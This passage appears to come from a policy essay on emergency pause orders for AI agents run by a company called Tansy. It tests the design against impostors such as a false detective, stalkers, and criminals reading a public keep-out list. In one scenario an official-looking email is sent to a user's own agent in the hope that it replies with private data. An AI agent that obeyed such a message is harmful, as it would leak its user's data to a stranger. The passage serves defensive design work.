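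Agents on users' own machines would need a public list of keep-out orders, which their software could check by default before visiting a site. Most users would probably leave that setting on. Criminals could use the list to find hospitals in trouble, so it might be safer to include some false entries or leave out the reasons for the orders. Hospitals would have to block any agents that didn't check the list, as far as they could recognize them.

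### A false officer asks for a user's emails

Suppose a caller claims to be a detective looking for a kidnapped child and demands a Tansy user's location and recent emails. The clause on permitted orders doesn't allow anyone to obtain data through the emergency line, so the person answering doesn't have to judge how convincing the caller is and can refer the request to Tansy's legal team.

The reporting clause, however, could give the false officer another way to get the emails. Suppose the officer registers with forged police papers and orders Tansy to pause the user's agent. Within 24 hours, Tansy sends "the sender" a full log of what the agent did, which may include the emails. Only the regulator should get the full log. The sender needs to know when the agents stopped and whether any are still active on its systems, and Tansy can report that without sharing anyone's messages.

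Even a confirmation could reveal that someone is a customer, for example if a stalker orders Tansy to pause the agent belonging to a particular phone number and the staff reply that they have done so. Staff should confirm that they received the order without revealing whether it matched anyone. Senders should also have to identify agents by the code in a message or call they received, not by a user's name or number.

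If the caller really is a detective, the child could die if Tansy refuses. Tansy therefore needs a separate, fast route for emergency data requests, in which staff call the police department back before releasing anything. AI Frontiers suggests keeping sensitive data with a neutral third party, which would release it only through due process after an agent had caused harm. That would stop a fooled employee from handing the data over, but it would also prevent its release in a kidnapping where the agent had done nothing wrong. The rule would need an exception for immediate danger to life, which impostors would try to use.

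If the agent runs on the user's own machine, Tansy has no emails to disclose. The false officer would have to trick the user, or send the agent an official-looking email and hope it replies with the data. No company employee would be there to refuse, so the software itself should require the user's approval before sending private data to a stranger.
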